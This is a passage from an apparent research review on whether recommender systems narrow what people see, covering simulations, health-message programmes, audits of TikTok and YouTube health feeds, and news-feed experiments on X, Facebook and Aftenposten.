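Noordeh and colleagues also tested whether one user could escape the narrowing by changing their own ratings. They tried several optimisation methods and simpler tactics, such as giving high ratings to random films or to films unlike those the user had watched. None widened the range of recommendations by much. They conclude that escape is infeasible, but the failure of the methods they tried doesn't prove that no method would work.

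Noordeh and colleagues stress that the fall in range was highly statistically significant, but a significant fall can still be small. Using records from a real shopping site, *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) found that the diversity of recommendations fell from 1.0960 to 1.0937 across all users. That is a drop of 0.2%, yet chance would almost never produce it (P = 6 × 10⁻¹¹). The fall was larger among people who tended to follow recommendations.

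Newer simulations model users more realistically but still don't include ratings. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model play each shopper, using a profile written from that shopper's real history. About 5,000 shoppers chose office products and 20,000 chose toys, over 15 rounds with retraining. Recommenders that generate a code for the next product, one piece at a time, kept each person's recommendations more varied than conventional recommenders that score every product. Larger generative models also kept more niche products in circulation. But each shopper had to pick one product from the list in every round and could not shop elsewhere, so this simulation has no equivalent of zero adoption.

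### Which assumptions fit a health programme

Some of these assumptions also fit health messaging. Like the simulated recommenders, many health programmes update their predictions as people respond, and pool responses from many users. A programme that sends one message a day also resembles a simulation with an adoption rate of 1, because recipients can't pick a different message. They can ignore it or ask a pharmacist, but the system alone determines which messages they receive. The selection rule therefore matters more than in the Amazon simulation, and assumptions about how people choose matter less.

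The finding about light buyers probably applies to health messaging too. In PERSPeCT's larger trial, 38% of the recommender's users never rated a message. A system that learns little about someone can't narrow their messages much to suit their tastes, although it can still send them whatever is popular.

PERSPeCT had 261 messages and the Taiwan app 311, far fewer than the thousands of films or artists in the simulations. A small pool narrows easily if the system may repeat messages, since five favourites can fill a month. If the system must send every suitable message before repeating one, as the Taiwan app did, the range a person sees over a few months is largely fixed in advance. The simulations of shopping and music allow unlimited repeats, which makes sense for coffee but not for a tip on avoiding cigarettes after dinner. Jiang and colleagues advise continually adding items, but a health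 programme can't easily do this because someone with clinical knowledge has to check every message.

None of these simulations models what people believe about health. The users simulated by Aridor and colleagues hold beliefs only about how much they will enjoy an item. Items such as coffee and electrical outlets express no viewpoint, and even Jiang's interest score records whether a person wants an item, not what the person believes. A smoker could want fewer messages about nicotine patches and still believe that patches work. The models therefore don't estimate how much health messages reinforce beliefs.

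Researchers simulate health programmes over months and years, but with other goals. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) simulates 100 patients for 730 days, with a daily recommendation of one of three actions or none. It includes one of the three, a motivating action, because patients so often drop out. The same simulation could track how often each patient receives each action and compare the results with a run that chooses actions at random.

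A small pool also makes it easier to prevent narrowing by choosing messages within each topic. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* simulated a recommender that picks the most popular items within each genre instead of overall, and each person's range rose significantly. A smoking programme could rotate through its four topics and use ratings only to choose the best message within each. The smoker would then get all four topics equally often, whatever the ratings, but would get more messages on topics they dislike.

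## Health videos on YouTube and TikTok

The smoking programmes chose from a few hundred messages that their designers had selected, so a feedback loop could at worst withhold something useful. Anyone can upload a video to YouTube or TikTok, so a feed that concentrates on one health topic may also show a person more false or harmful material about it. The psychiatrist Anthony Yeung examined 100 top TikTok videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and judged about half misleading.

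A site can learn from feedback without opening its pool in this way. Li, O'Hara and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Health Information Recommendation Using Crowdsourced Refinement in Web-Based Health Information Applications*, describe EndoZone, an Australian site about endometriosis. Experts verify the advice, rules select what suits a person's symptoms, and feedback from similar users determines only the order in which it appears.

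Video platforms also rely on different signals. TikTok's For You page, the feed people see when they open the app, depends heavily on implicit feedback, such as how long someone watches before swiping.

### Test accounts and donated histories

Researchers outside the companies can't inspect the software, so they either run test accounts or ask real users for their viewing histories.

A test account is a new profile operated by a script. The script might watch every fitness video to the end and skip everything else, while a second account skips everything. If the two feeds diverge, the watching caused it, because the accounts differ in nothing else. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, cloned accounts by recording the viewing data that one account sent to TikTok and replaying it from new accounts, which gave them the same history. As a check, they fetched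 the next 200 videos for an original account and four clones. All five feeds contained similar numbers of cooking videos, and far more than feeds without a history. Researchers can then make each clone behave differently, which comes close to showing what the same person would have received without the feedback.

Scripted accounts can't reproduce the boredom, distress or curiosity of real users. Small audits also reveal little about how common a problem is. *Scary Feeds*, a test of Instagram accounts for teenagers by the campaign group Accountable Tech, reports that four out of five accounts were recommended body-image or disordered-eating content.

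Donated viewing histories come from real people and often cover years. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can pass on to researchers. *What the Tech Giants don't want you to know* (2025), a report by Analysis & Numbers for the Danish government, used 17 million records donated by 219 people. It estimated that 2% of the videos in TikTok feeds and 1.8% of those on YouTube were potentially harmful. The most active tenth of TikTok users watched an average of 895 videos a day, so at that rate they would see about 18 potentially harmful ones daily. But the donors volunteered, so they may not resemble other young Danes, and the files don't record why the algorithm chose each video.

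*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes earlier work that combined browsing histories with automated accounts to study how TikTok balances familiar content against exploration.

### Mental-health videos on TikTok

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran 30 new TikTok accounts for the first week of January 2026. On the first day each account made two searches and watched seven results from each. Half the accounts searched for phrases that express distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help, with phrases such as "depression help". Every account then scrolled through 40 videos a day, while a language model identified the ones about mental health. After the searches, the accounts differed only in how long they watched:

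| Behaviour | Time on mental-health videos | Time on other videos | Mental-health share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | About 32 seconds | About 7 seconds | About 45% |
| Passive | 6–8 seconds | 6–8 seconds | 16–20% |
| Avoidant | About 7 seconds | About 32 seconds | 11–13% |

All groups started at a similar level. In the engaged accounts, the share rose for several days and then levelled off. In the others, it fell sharply on the second day and stayed low.

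The wording of the search had little effect on how many mental-health videos accounts received, but it changed the mix. Among engaged accounts, those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones, while those that had asked for help received more supportive ones. Harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm, still reached accounts that had asked for help. The model's labels are rough. Compared with one person's labels for 100 videos, they scored about 65% for harmful content and 64% for supportive content on F1, a measure that penalises both missed videos and false alarms.

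Jamie and colleagues conclude that one search has a lasting effect, because even accounts set to avoid mental-health videos kept receiving them. The study can't establish this, because every account searched for mental health on the first day, so there is no baseline for how many such videos a new account would receive without searching. The software also needed about seven seconds to classify a video before it could skip, whereas a person who dislikes a video can leave much sooner.

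A feed in which 45% of videos concern one topic has narrowed, but how much depends on how the other videos are spread across topics. Suppose a feed covers 20 topics equally. If one grows to 45% and the other 19 share the remainder equally, the effective number of topics falls from 20 to about 10. Jamie and colleagues report only the mental-health share, which is not enough to calculate the effective number.

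Real users seem to find mental health videos harder to get rid of than videos about cats or politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025), carried a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos from the histories of nearly 900 US users. For each video, the Post compared how many of the user's previous 50 and next 50 videos were on the same topic, then averaged the change separately for videos watched almost to the end and videos skipped. Undoing the effect of one watched video took 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 for mental health.

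TikTok's spokesperson, Mahsau Cullinane, called the method incomplete and said it doesn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works". The method does have a problem, because people choose what to watch. Someone who finishes a video about ADHD may search for the condition the same evening, and the calculation would attribute the videos that follow to that one viewing. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on related research, suggested that people may want mental health videos only sometimes. If so, they watch some and skip others, which gives the algorithm mixed signals that it wouldn't get from a scripted account.

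### Eating disorders and body image

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared a month of TikTok data donated by 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 healthy people. The data covered 1.03 million videos. The feeds of people with eating disorders contained 146% more videos about appearance, 335% more about dieting, 142% more about exercise and 4,343% more "toxic" eating-disorder videos, the study's term for content resembling pro-anorexia material.

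The last figure means about 44 times as much, partly because healthy people received almost none. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of them with anorexia. These may be the same 42 people. In a month, the median participant received about 14 videos that promoted eating disorders, out of roughly 4,200. Dieting and exercise videos are far more ordinary, and TikTok has less reason to remove them.

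The two groups, people with and without eating disorders, spent similar amounts of time on TikTok. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), a review that discusses the 2024 results, reports that people with eating disorders were slightly more likely than others to engage actively with dieting videos but much more likely to receive them. The review suggests that the feed was responding to passive signals such as watch time. A person recovering from anorexia may be unable to look away from a video about someone's daily calories, and their watch time doesn't show whether they enjoyed it.

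People who look for support may still see harmful material. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, half of 250 popular posts with recovery hashtags contained material that reinforced eating disorders, such as calorie counts or before-and-after pictures. Among Griffiths and colleagues' 42 data donors, those who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders (a correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after allowing for TikTok use). The algorithm might link the two kinds of video because the same people linger on both, or people might have searched for both. The researchers say their data can't establish the mechanism. They found no relation between either kind of video and the severity of symptoms, though with 42 people they could have missed a moderate one.

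Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) reports that Meta, which owns Instagram, found a similar gap in internal research. According to the journalist 段智恆's summary of the story for the news site cnyes, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then sampled the posts they saw over three months. For the 223 who said Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies, 10.5% of posts showed prominent body parts, judged people's bodies or concerned disordered eating, compared with 3.3% for the others.

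Meta's researchers cautioned that this was a correlation and that some teenagers may have sought the posts out. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the research reflected the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that Meta would aim to match teenagers' content to the PG-13 film rating. The posts did not break Instagram's rules, so removing banned material more strictly would not have closed the gap. TikTok's general statement in The Independent's *‘Being fed that content messed with my head’* has the same limitation, because the company promises to remove videos that glorify eating disorders but doesn't mention recommendations of ordinary diet videos.

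### Medical misinformation on YouTube

The evidence suggests that exposure to low-credibility health videos on YouTube is concentrated in a small group of viewers. Lyons, King and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*, surveyed 1,059 US adults and tracked their web browsing and YouTube viewing for about four weeks in late 2023. Low-credibility sources accounted for about 3% of visits to health websites and 10% of views of health videos on YouTube. A tenth of the participants accounted for 77% of all exposure to these sources. Exposure was higher among people over 60 and people with false beliefs about cancer.

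That last finding could mean that believers look for such videos, that the videos persuade people, or both. The study tracked what people watched, so a video someone found by searching counts the same as one YouTube recommended. It also rated sources instead of individual videos, and a credible source can still produce a poor video.

Researchers can use test accounts to study recommendations separately from viewers' choices. In 2021, Tomlein and colleagues had such accounts watch conspiracy videos on YouTube and then videos debunking them. YouTube then recommended fewer conspiracy videos. Viewers can therefore steer a feed away from a topic by watching other material, if they want to.

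### Whether a feed follows an interest or deepens it

A feed can follow an interest by supplying more of what a person already wants, or deepen it by making the person want more or hold a belief more strongly. The two can look identical in a viewing history. If someone watches three videos about ADHD in March and thirty in June, their interest may have grown independently of TikTok, or TikTok may have caused it to grow.

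Test accounts measure how strongly a feed responds to a fixed interest. The engaged accounts in Jamie's audit treated mental-health videos the same way every day, so the growing share of these videos in their feeds came from TikTok and not from any change in the viewer. But scripted accounts can't measure how a real user's interest might deepen in response to the feed. They capture only the system's half of the feedback loop, which Jiang and colleagues modelled as a filter bubble.

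For *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 young people in the UK with experience of disordered eating. Some recalled watching a single recovery video and then receiving a run of harmful ones. In other interviews, reported in Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, adults with eating disorders said that their feeds had pushed diet content at them and had also led them to recovery support. Neither group could compare its feed with one that ignored its behaviour.

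Studies that follow people over time can help show whether the viewing or the health problem came first. Griffiths and colleagues' review describes a nine-week study of 252 female undergraduates in which those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with restrictive diet videos. This is consistent with a feed responding to an existing problem. Symptoms also rose during the study, but the analysis mixed differences between people with changes within each person, so it can't show that the videos caused the rise. A study of 229 Belgian girls over about nine months separated these differences from changes within each girl and found no effect of TikTok use on body image in either direction, but it had too few participants to detect a modest effect.

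In short experiments, young women were less satisfied with their bodies after watching pro-anorexia or dieting videos. These experiments show that the videos can do harm, but they didn't test whether feedback delivers enough of them to do so. Testing whether feedback deepens users' exposure would require randomly assigning real users to feeds that do or don't learn from their behaviour, which none of these studies did.

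### What "Not interested" does

Clicking "Not interested" on a video is the closest parallel to rating a health message as irrelevant. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested it in August 2022 with 140 YouTube accounts, one of which failed. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four subjects, which were the political left, the political right, the alt-right and opposition to religion. It then tried 40 times to get rid of the subject using a single method. The researchers compared the top ten homepage recommendations before and after:

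| What the account did | Average change in the subject's share of the homepage | Subjects with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked "Not interested" on a recommended video | −88% | 4 of 4 |
| Deleted videos from its watch history | −77% | 3 of 4 |
| Clicked "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 4 of 4 |
| Disliked videos it had already watched | −45% | 2 of 4 |
| Watched neutral news instead | −38% | 2 of 4 |
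| Opened a recommended video and disliked it | −30% | 2 of 4 |
| Only refreshed the page | +32% | 0 of 4 |

Each combination of method and subject had five accounts, which received 50 recommendations in total. For opposition to religion, "Not interested" cut the share from 42% (21 videos) to 2% (one video).

The "Not interested" button removed more than the videos an account had rejected. After an account used it, no homepage recommendations came from the channels on which it had been clicked, and at most 10% came from other channels on the same subject. After "Don't recommend channel", 16–24% still came from other channels on the same subject. "Not interested" resembles a low rating in Rocchio's method or matrix factorisation in that it also affects similar videos.

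None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a video that was already playing. The researchers always checked these recommendations beside a video on the unwanted subject, where related videos are expected. A person could clear a subject from the homepage and still see it again after opening one video.

In the same paper's survey of US adults, 44% had not heard of the "Not interested" button. Among those who had, and who had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. They rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5, below "Don't recommend channel" at 4.1, although "Not interested" had worked better on the accounts.

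Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok's "Not interested" button, which users reach through the share menu or by holding a finger on the video. They first trained each account on one of three topics by searching for the topic, watching 25 results and then scrolling through 200 videos, watching only those on the topic. In a preliminary test with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next feed for copies of a trained account that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was about the same as for accounts with no history. This was a hard test for the button, because the copies that used it watched each cooking video before rejecting it.

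The main experiment repeated the comparison five times for each topic. Afterwards, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if such an account then received significantly more videos on the topic than one that kept rejecting it:

| Topic | Share after training (untrained account) | Runs in which "Not interested" beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
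|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% (8.5%) | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% (1.5%) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% (1.5%) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the person. Someone trying to stop gambling needs the feed to keep leaving out gambling videos, but a smoker who dismissed messages about medicines in January and becomes curious in March needs it to show them again. The button seems to make rejection last longer, but this may be partly because it left few videos on the topic, and an account can only watch a topic again if TikTok still shows it some. Kaplan and colleagues limited each phase to 200 videos partly to avoid removing the topic from the feed completely.

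These results seem to conflict with users' complaints. A woman with obsessive compulsive disorder told the Post that clicking "Not interested" no longer seemed to work on the videos that made her anxious. Real users are less persistent than scripts, and even a statistically clear drop in upsetting videos can still leave more than a person can bear. According to Griffiths and colleagues' review, nobody has tested the button for people with eating disorders. TikTok also has a menu for adjusting how often 12 topics appear, but mental health isn't one of them.

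Both audits treated the rejected topic as something the user was better off without, but the same controls could also remove useful information. A person who distrusts vaccines could click "Not interested" on every video from a health agency, and if the button worked as it did in these tests, similar videos from other agencies would disappear too. Neither audit included accounts that rejected sound medical advice.

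### The European rules

Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires very large platforms such as YouTube and TikTok to assess the risks their services create, including risks to public health and mental well-being. Lasser and Poechhacker (2025), in *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, argue that such broad risks are hard to turn into concrete changes to an algorithm.

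Article 38 more specifically requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to infer things such as someone's interests. Such a feed can't narrow in response to what a person watches. It also can't adjust when a person wants to avoid diet videos, so for someone with an eating disorder it could be better or worse than the personalised feed, depending on what is popular that week. Researchers could compare the two feeds using test accounts in Europe. Jamie and colleagues gave their test accounts US internet addresses, so the Act did not cover them.

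## News recommenders and the range of news people see

Researchers have studied the filter-bubble claim most with news and political posts, including in experiments that randomly assigned real users to different feeds, which the health-video studies lacked. Nearly all of these systems learn from clicks and follows instead of ratings. Separate studies examine the range of news that software offers, the range that readers would choose anyway, and readers' opinions, and the findings differ among the three.

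### The range that software offers

Early tests found little narrowing. In 2018 Mario Haim and colleagues compared personalised and standard versions of Google News and found only small differences in content, although the service as a whole favoured some outlets over others. That year Judith Möller and colleagues applied several recommendation methods to articles from the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. The recommended sets were about as varied as the editors' selections, and using readers' histories could widen the range of topics. Neither study followed readers for months while their clicks reshaped the selection.

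Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, report a test with about 58,000 subscribers to the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. For 34 days from late November 2023, subscribers saw one of two versions of the front page on their phones. In both, editors placed the first four articles and a few others by hand, and software ranked most of the rest. In one version, the software used popularity, recency and past click rates. In the other, a fifth of each article's score came from matrix factorisation of subscribers' past clicks, the family of methods that PERSPeCT applied to star ratings.

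On an average day, members of the personalised group saw 245 different newspaper articles between them, compared with 142 for the other group. The articles they saw were also spread slightly more evenly across sections, with a Gini coefficient of 0.615 against 0.650. The difference was smaller for the articles they clicked on (0.542 against 0.552).

These are totals for about 28,000 people in each group, and a group's range can widen while each person's narrows. Holzleitner and colleagues do not report how varied each subscriber's front page was, so the trial doesn't show whether individuals saw a wider or narrower range.

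An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, provides the individual comparison. In 2023 users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a feed in which an algorithm reordered those posts and added others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid some participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. The researchers could therefore compare what the same person would see with and without the algorithm:

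| Type of account | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Other | 4.5% | 4.7% |

The effective number of account types, calculated the same way as the effective number of topics, falls modestly from 3.8 to 3.4, even though the algorithm cut the share of posts from news outlets by more than half.

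The range of political viewpoints did not narrow in the same way. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic ones, so the algorithm gave Democrats a slightly wider mix of views. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%.

An earlier study of the same platform, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, found that the algorithm favoured posts that matched some users' politics. For 51 participants on the far left, it amplified posts from far-left accounts they followed by about 22% (95% confidence interval 5% to 43%). It reduced posts from right-leaning accounts they followed by an estimated 11%, but the interval runs from a 33% reduction to a 12% increase, so it is unclear whether these users saw less from the right.

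### What readers choose for themselves

Readers also narrow their own news. In 2015 researchers at Facebook compared the news that users' friends shared, the part of it that the ranking algorithm showed users, and the part that users clicked. They concluded that users' own choices limited exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined a mobile news app whose readers choose topics and sources when they sign up and can change them later. This choice is the nearest news equivalent to asking smokers which subjects matter to them. The logs cover January to June 2026 and include 1,583 user profiles, and Park could match 698 of these with clicks.

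For 77% of those readers, the topic they clicked most was among the topics they had chosen. When Park reassigned the choices at random, the figure was still 55–62%, depending on the method. The choices were worse at predicting the rest of what people read. When each reader's chosen topics were combined with their three most clicked, on average fewer than a quarter of the topics were in both lists.

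The recommendations were more varied than the clicks. The largest category accounted for 37% of recommended articles and 69% of opened ones. Part of that gap arises because someone who opens two articles can cover at most two topics, while a list of 20 can cover many more. To account for this, Park drew random samples from each reader's recommendations, each with as many articles as the reader had opened, and compared them with the clicks.

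The result then depended on the measure. One was normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its highest possible value for the number of topics present. Before the samples were matched in size, recommendations scored 0.288 higher than clicks on average. After matching, the gap was 0.032 among readers with at least five clicks and 0.010, close to zero, among those with at least ten. The other measure is the sum of the squared topic shares, which equals 1 when every article is on one topic. On this measure, clicks remained more concentrated than recommendations, by 0.082.

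The two measures can disagree. Suppose a reader opens five articles on politics and five on sport, and a matched sample of ten recommendations covers five topics, with 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 articles. Normalised entropy is 1 for the clicks and 0.91 for the recommendations, so the clicks look more varied. But the sum of squared shares is 0.50 for the clicks and 0.26 for the recommendations, because the clicks cover two topics instead of five. Normalised entropy measures only how evenly the articles are spread over the topics present, so the sum of squares is the better guide here. It suggests that these readers concentrated on fewer topics than the app offered.

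The recommendation list had little influence on what readers read. On days when a reader had a list, it contained 11.3% of the articles the reader opened, compared with 9.1% expected by chance from the articles on everyone's lists that day. About 65% of clicks came from headline sections.

Software can have more influence when it chooses all the options people see. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Each participant saw a first video, then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. In the balanced version, two recommendations took the same side as the video just watched and two took the other side. In the slanted version, three took the same side and one took the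 other.

Across three experiments with about 2,500 people each, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had picked at random. Switching from balanced to slanted recommendations raised the share of own-side videos by 6 points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. In this setting, the recommendations affected what people watched at least as much as their own preferences did. Preferences may matter more on a familiar site, because participants had trouble telling some videos' politics from the thumbnail.

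### Whether a different selection changes opinions

In an experiment published in 2021, the economist Ro'ee Levy randomly offered Facebook users the chance to follow conservative or liberal news outlets. The offers changed which news sites people visited, and following outlets from the other side made people slightly less hostile to the opposing party. Levy found no evidence that their political opinions changed. Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from outlets that shared their views, even when they had chosen to follow both.

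Academics working with Meta then ran larger trials on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election and published the first results in 2023. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months changed how much political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In another trial, cutting the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third also had no detectable effect on attitudes. Lasser and Poechhacker note that critics have questioned the results because Meta made other, undocumented changes to its recommendations at the same time.

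Gauthier and colleagues' trial on X shows one way such a test can miss an effect. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023 and paid them to stay on it. Some had used the chronological feed before the trial and the rest the algorithmic one, so the trial tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

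Switching on the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those moved to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party didn't change. Among the 3,759 people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

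The difference probably comes from the accounts people followed. Users who moved to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the trial, those chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off leaves these follows in place. In the Meta trials, almost everyone had used the algorithm for years before researchers removed it, so it could have changed opinions earlier without the trials detecting it.

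Another explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence. They were older and more educated on average. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for such differences, but they couldn't measure traits such as a desire for control.

The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, although the trial was too small to test this reliably. If that pattern is real, it is closer to reinforcing existing beliefs than to converting people. But the algorithm barely changed the balance of political views in the feeds of Republicans and independents. Opinions can therefore harden even when the range of views people see hardly narrows, perhaps because the algorithm shows posts from more persuasive accounts or fewer posts from news outlets.

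Liu and colleagues found the reverse. Slanted recommendations clearly changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy opinions, and most of the effects on opinions were indistinguishable from zero. Both exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1 and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. In a fourth, participants watched a fixed series of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, which also made little difference.

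The videos themselves could persuade people. Moderates answered differently at the end depending on whether the first video was liberal or conservative, and the estimated differences were up to two or three times the smallest effect the trials could reliably detect. It hardly mattered whether the next menu offered two or three videos from the same side.

Reactions to single posts are easier to detect. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users said how each post made them feel about their own political group and the opposing one. Posts the algorithm selected for engagement made them feel warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than posts from the chronological feed did. This is consistent with the Meta trials, because irritation at one post may fade before a survey weeks later.

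### Why the studies disagree

Reviews of this literature have reached different conclusions. In *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023) reported evidence that filter bubbles exist and proposed more diverse recommendations as a remedy. Sadiq and Shukla (2026) concluded that the evidence fits a partial narrowing of exposure better than total enclosure. They treat filter bubbles as a matter of degree, because a system can make some information harder to find without removing it.

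Sadiq and Shukla searched two databases for papers on recommenders that mentioned filter bubbles, echo chambers or selective exposure. The 60 studies they reviewed included 23 experiments, 14 modelling or simulation studies and three audits. The designs were too different to combine statistically, so Sadiq and Shukla grouped the findings by theme. One author did the initial coding and the other reviewed it.

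The sentence about partial narrowing has less evidence behind it than 60 studies would suggest, because it cites only four papers. Two of them, one titled "Pitch proposal", present the same proposal for measuring diversity in news. The third concerns trade-offs in recommender design, and the fourth is a simulation. None followed real readers over time. The conclusion is still reasonable because it matches what Gauthier and colleagues saw on X, where news outlets lost more than half their share of the feed but did not disappear.

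Sadiq and Shukla found direct evidence of a feedback loop in only 14 of the 60 studies. They counted evidence as direct if a study showed people's responses at one step changing what they saw at the next, even if the loop existed only in a computer model. Simulations tended to show more polarisation than experiments with real users, which usually found limited effects that depended on the circumstances.

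The most obvious difference between the trials is duration. Participants on the YouTube-like site watched for 23 minutes on average, while the X trial lasted seven weeks. Both could miss slow effects, since diversity took months to decline in the simulations. But duration can't fully explain the results, because the Meta trials lasted longest and found no change in attitudes. The X results suggest that it matters more whether people were already using the algorithm. Removing an algorithm from long-standing users measures how quickly its effects wear off, while introducing one measures how quickly they build up.

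The two tests also used different comparison groups, so they could have found opposite effects even if both algorithms had worked in the same way. Aftenposten's popularity ranking was already narrow because it favoured the same articles for everyone, so personalisation widened the range across readers as a group. The chronological feed on X was full of news outlets that users had chosen to follow, so the algorithm's entertainment posts pushed news out.

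Researchers also disagree about what counts as something a person has seen. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, ran a 38-day experiment on The Washington Post's search page with 37,561 readers. One group saw ordinary search results. The other saw the same kind of results below an answer that a language model wrote from up to five of the newspaper's articles. The answers depended on the query and not on the reader's history, so the experiment tested a search tool rather than personalised selection.

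The average reader's effective number of topics rose from 4.58 to 5.55 with the answers. The higher figure counts every displayed answer as read, even if the reader only glanced at it, and takes the answer's topics from the articles it cites. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, the range of topics per reader did not change significantly. The true gain depends on how many people read the answers, which the logs don't record.

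Readers can see a wide range of topics but a narrow range of viewpoints. For example, someone who reads articles on the economy, crime and health from one conservative outlet sees three topics but one political perspective. Park, Holzleitner and Lee measured topics or sections, while Liu and colleagues studied political viewpoints on a single topic. Results on topic range are therefore weak evidence about viewpoint range, and vice versa.

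### Ranking for variety

The simplest remedy is to switch personalisation off. On X, people who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets, and their use of the platform fell only slightly (by 0.06 standard deviations, P = .08). The chronological feed noticeably reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. Political attitudes did not change on any of the three platforms.

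Newspapers have tried adjusting how they rank articles. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Feng Lu and colleagues with about 1,100 readers of a Dutch financial newspaper. For ten days, one group got recommendations based on the content of articles they had read, and the other got a version that favoured newer articles. The second group's recommendations were more diverse and surprising, with no significant change in accuracy. This is encouraging, but a ten-day test of this size could miss a modest loss of interest.

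At Aftenposten, variety and clicks both increased, at least for the group as a whole. Readers in the personalised group clicked on 60% of the articles they saw, compared with 52% in the other group. Most of the improvement came from readers scrolling past fewer articles, since clicks per reader rose by only 1%. The share of clicks that readers abandoned almost at once stayed the same, so they were not opening more articles by mistake. The trial measured satisfaction only through such behaviour.

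Nudges can also broaden what people watch. Liu and colleagues describe a trial by Muhammad Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges increased the amount of balanced news participants watched but did not detectably change their attitudes.

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people from different groups like. Suppose a platform has 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning readers. Post A gets 80 likes from the left and 10 from the right, and post B gets 40 from each. Ranking by total likes puts A first, with 90 against 80. A simple bridging rule could score each post by its likes from the group that liked it less, which puts B first, with 40 against 10. X uses a more complex version to decide which reader-written notes to attach to misleading posts.

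In the example, the platform loses 10 of its 90 likes by using bridging. Lasser and Poechhacker cite early evidence that bridging increases agreement between groups. They also warn that changes of this kind can reduce engagement and that bridging may suppress controversial topics. If the left likes one post about abortion and the right likes another, both posts get low scores, and readers on each side may see nothing on the subject. Bridging therefore reduces one-sidedness but can narrow the range of topics.

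Ranking that targets hostility has had more effect on feelings. Gauthier and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which a browser extension moved posts up or down people's X feeds if the posts expressed anti-democratic attitudes or animosity towards the other party. This changed how users felt about that party. The extension targeted the tone of posts and did not try to widen the range of topics or views.

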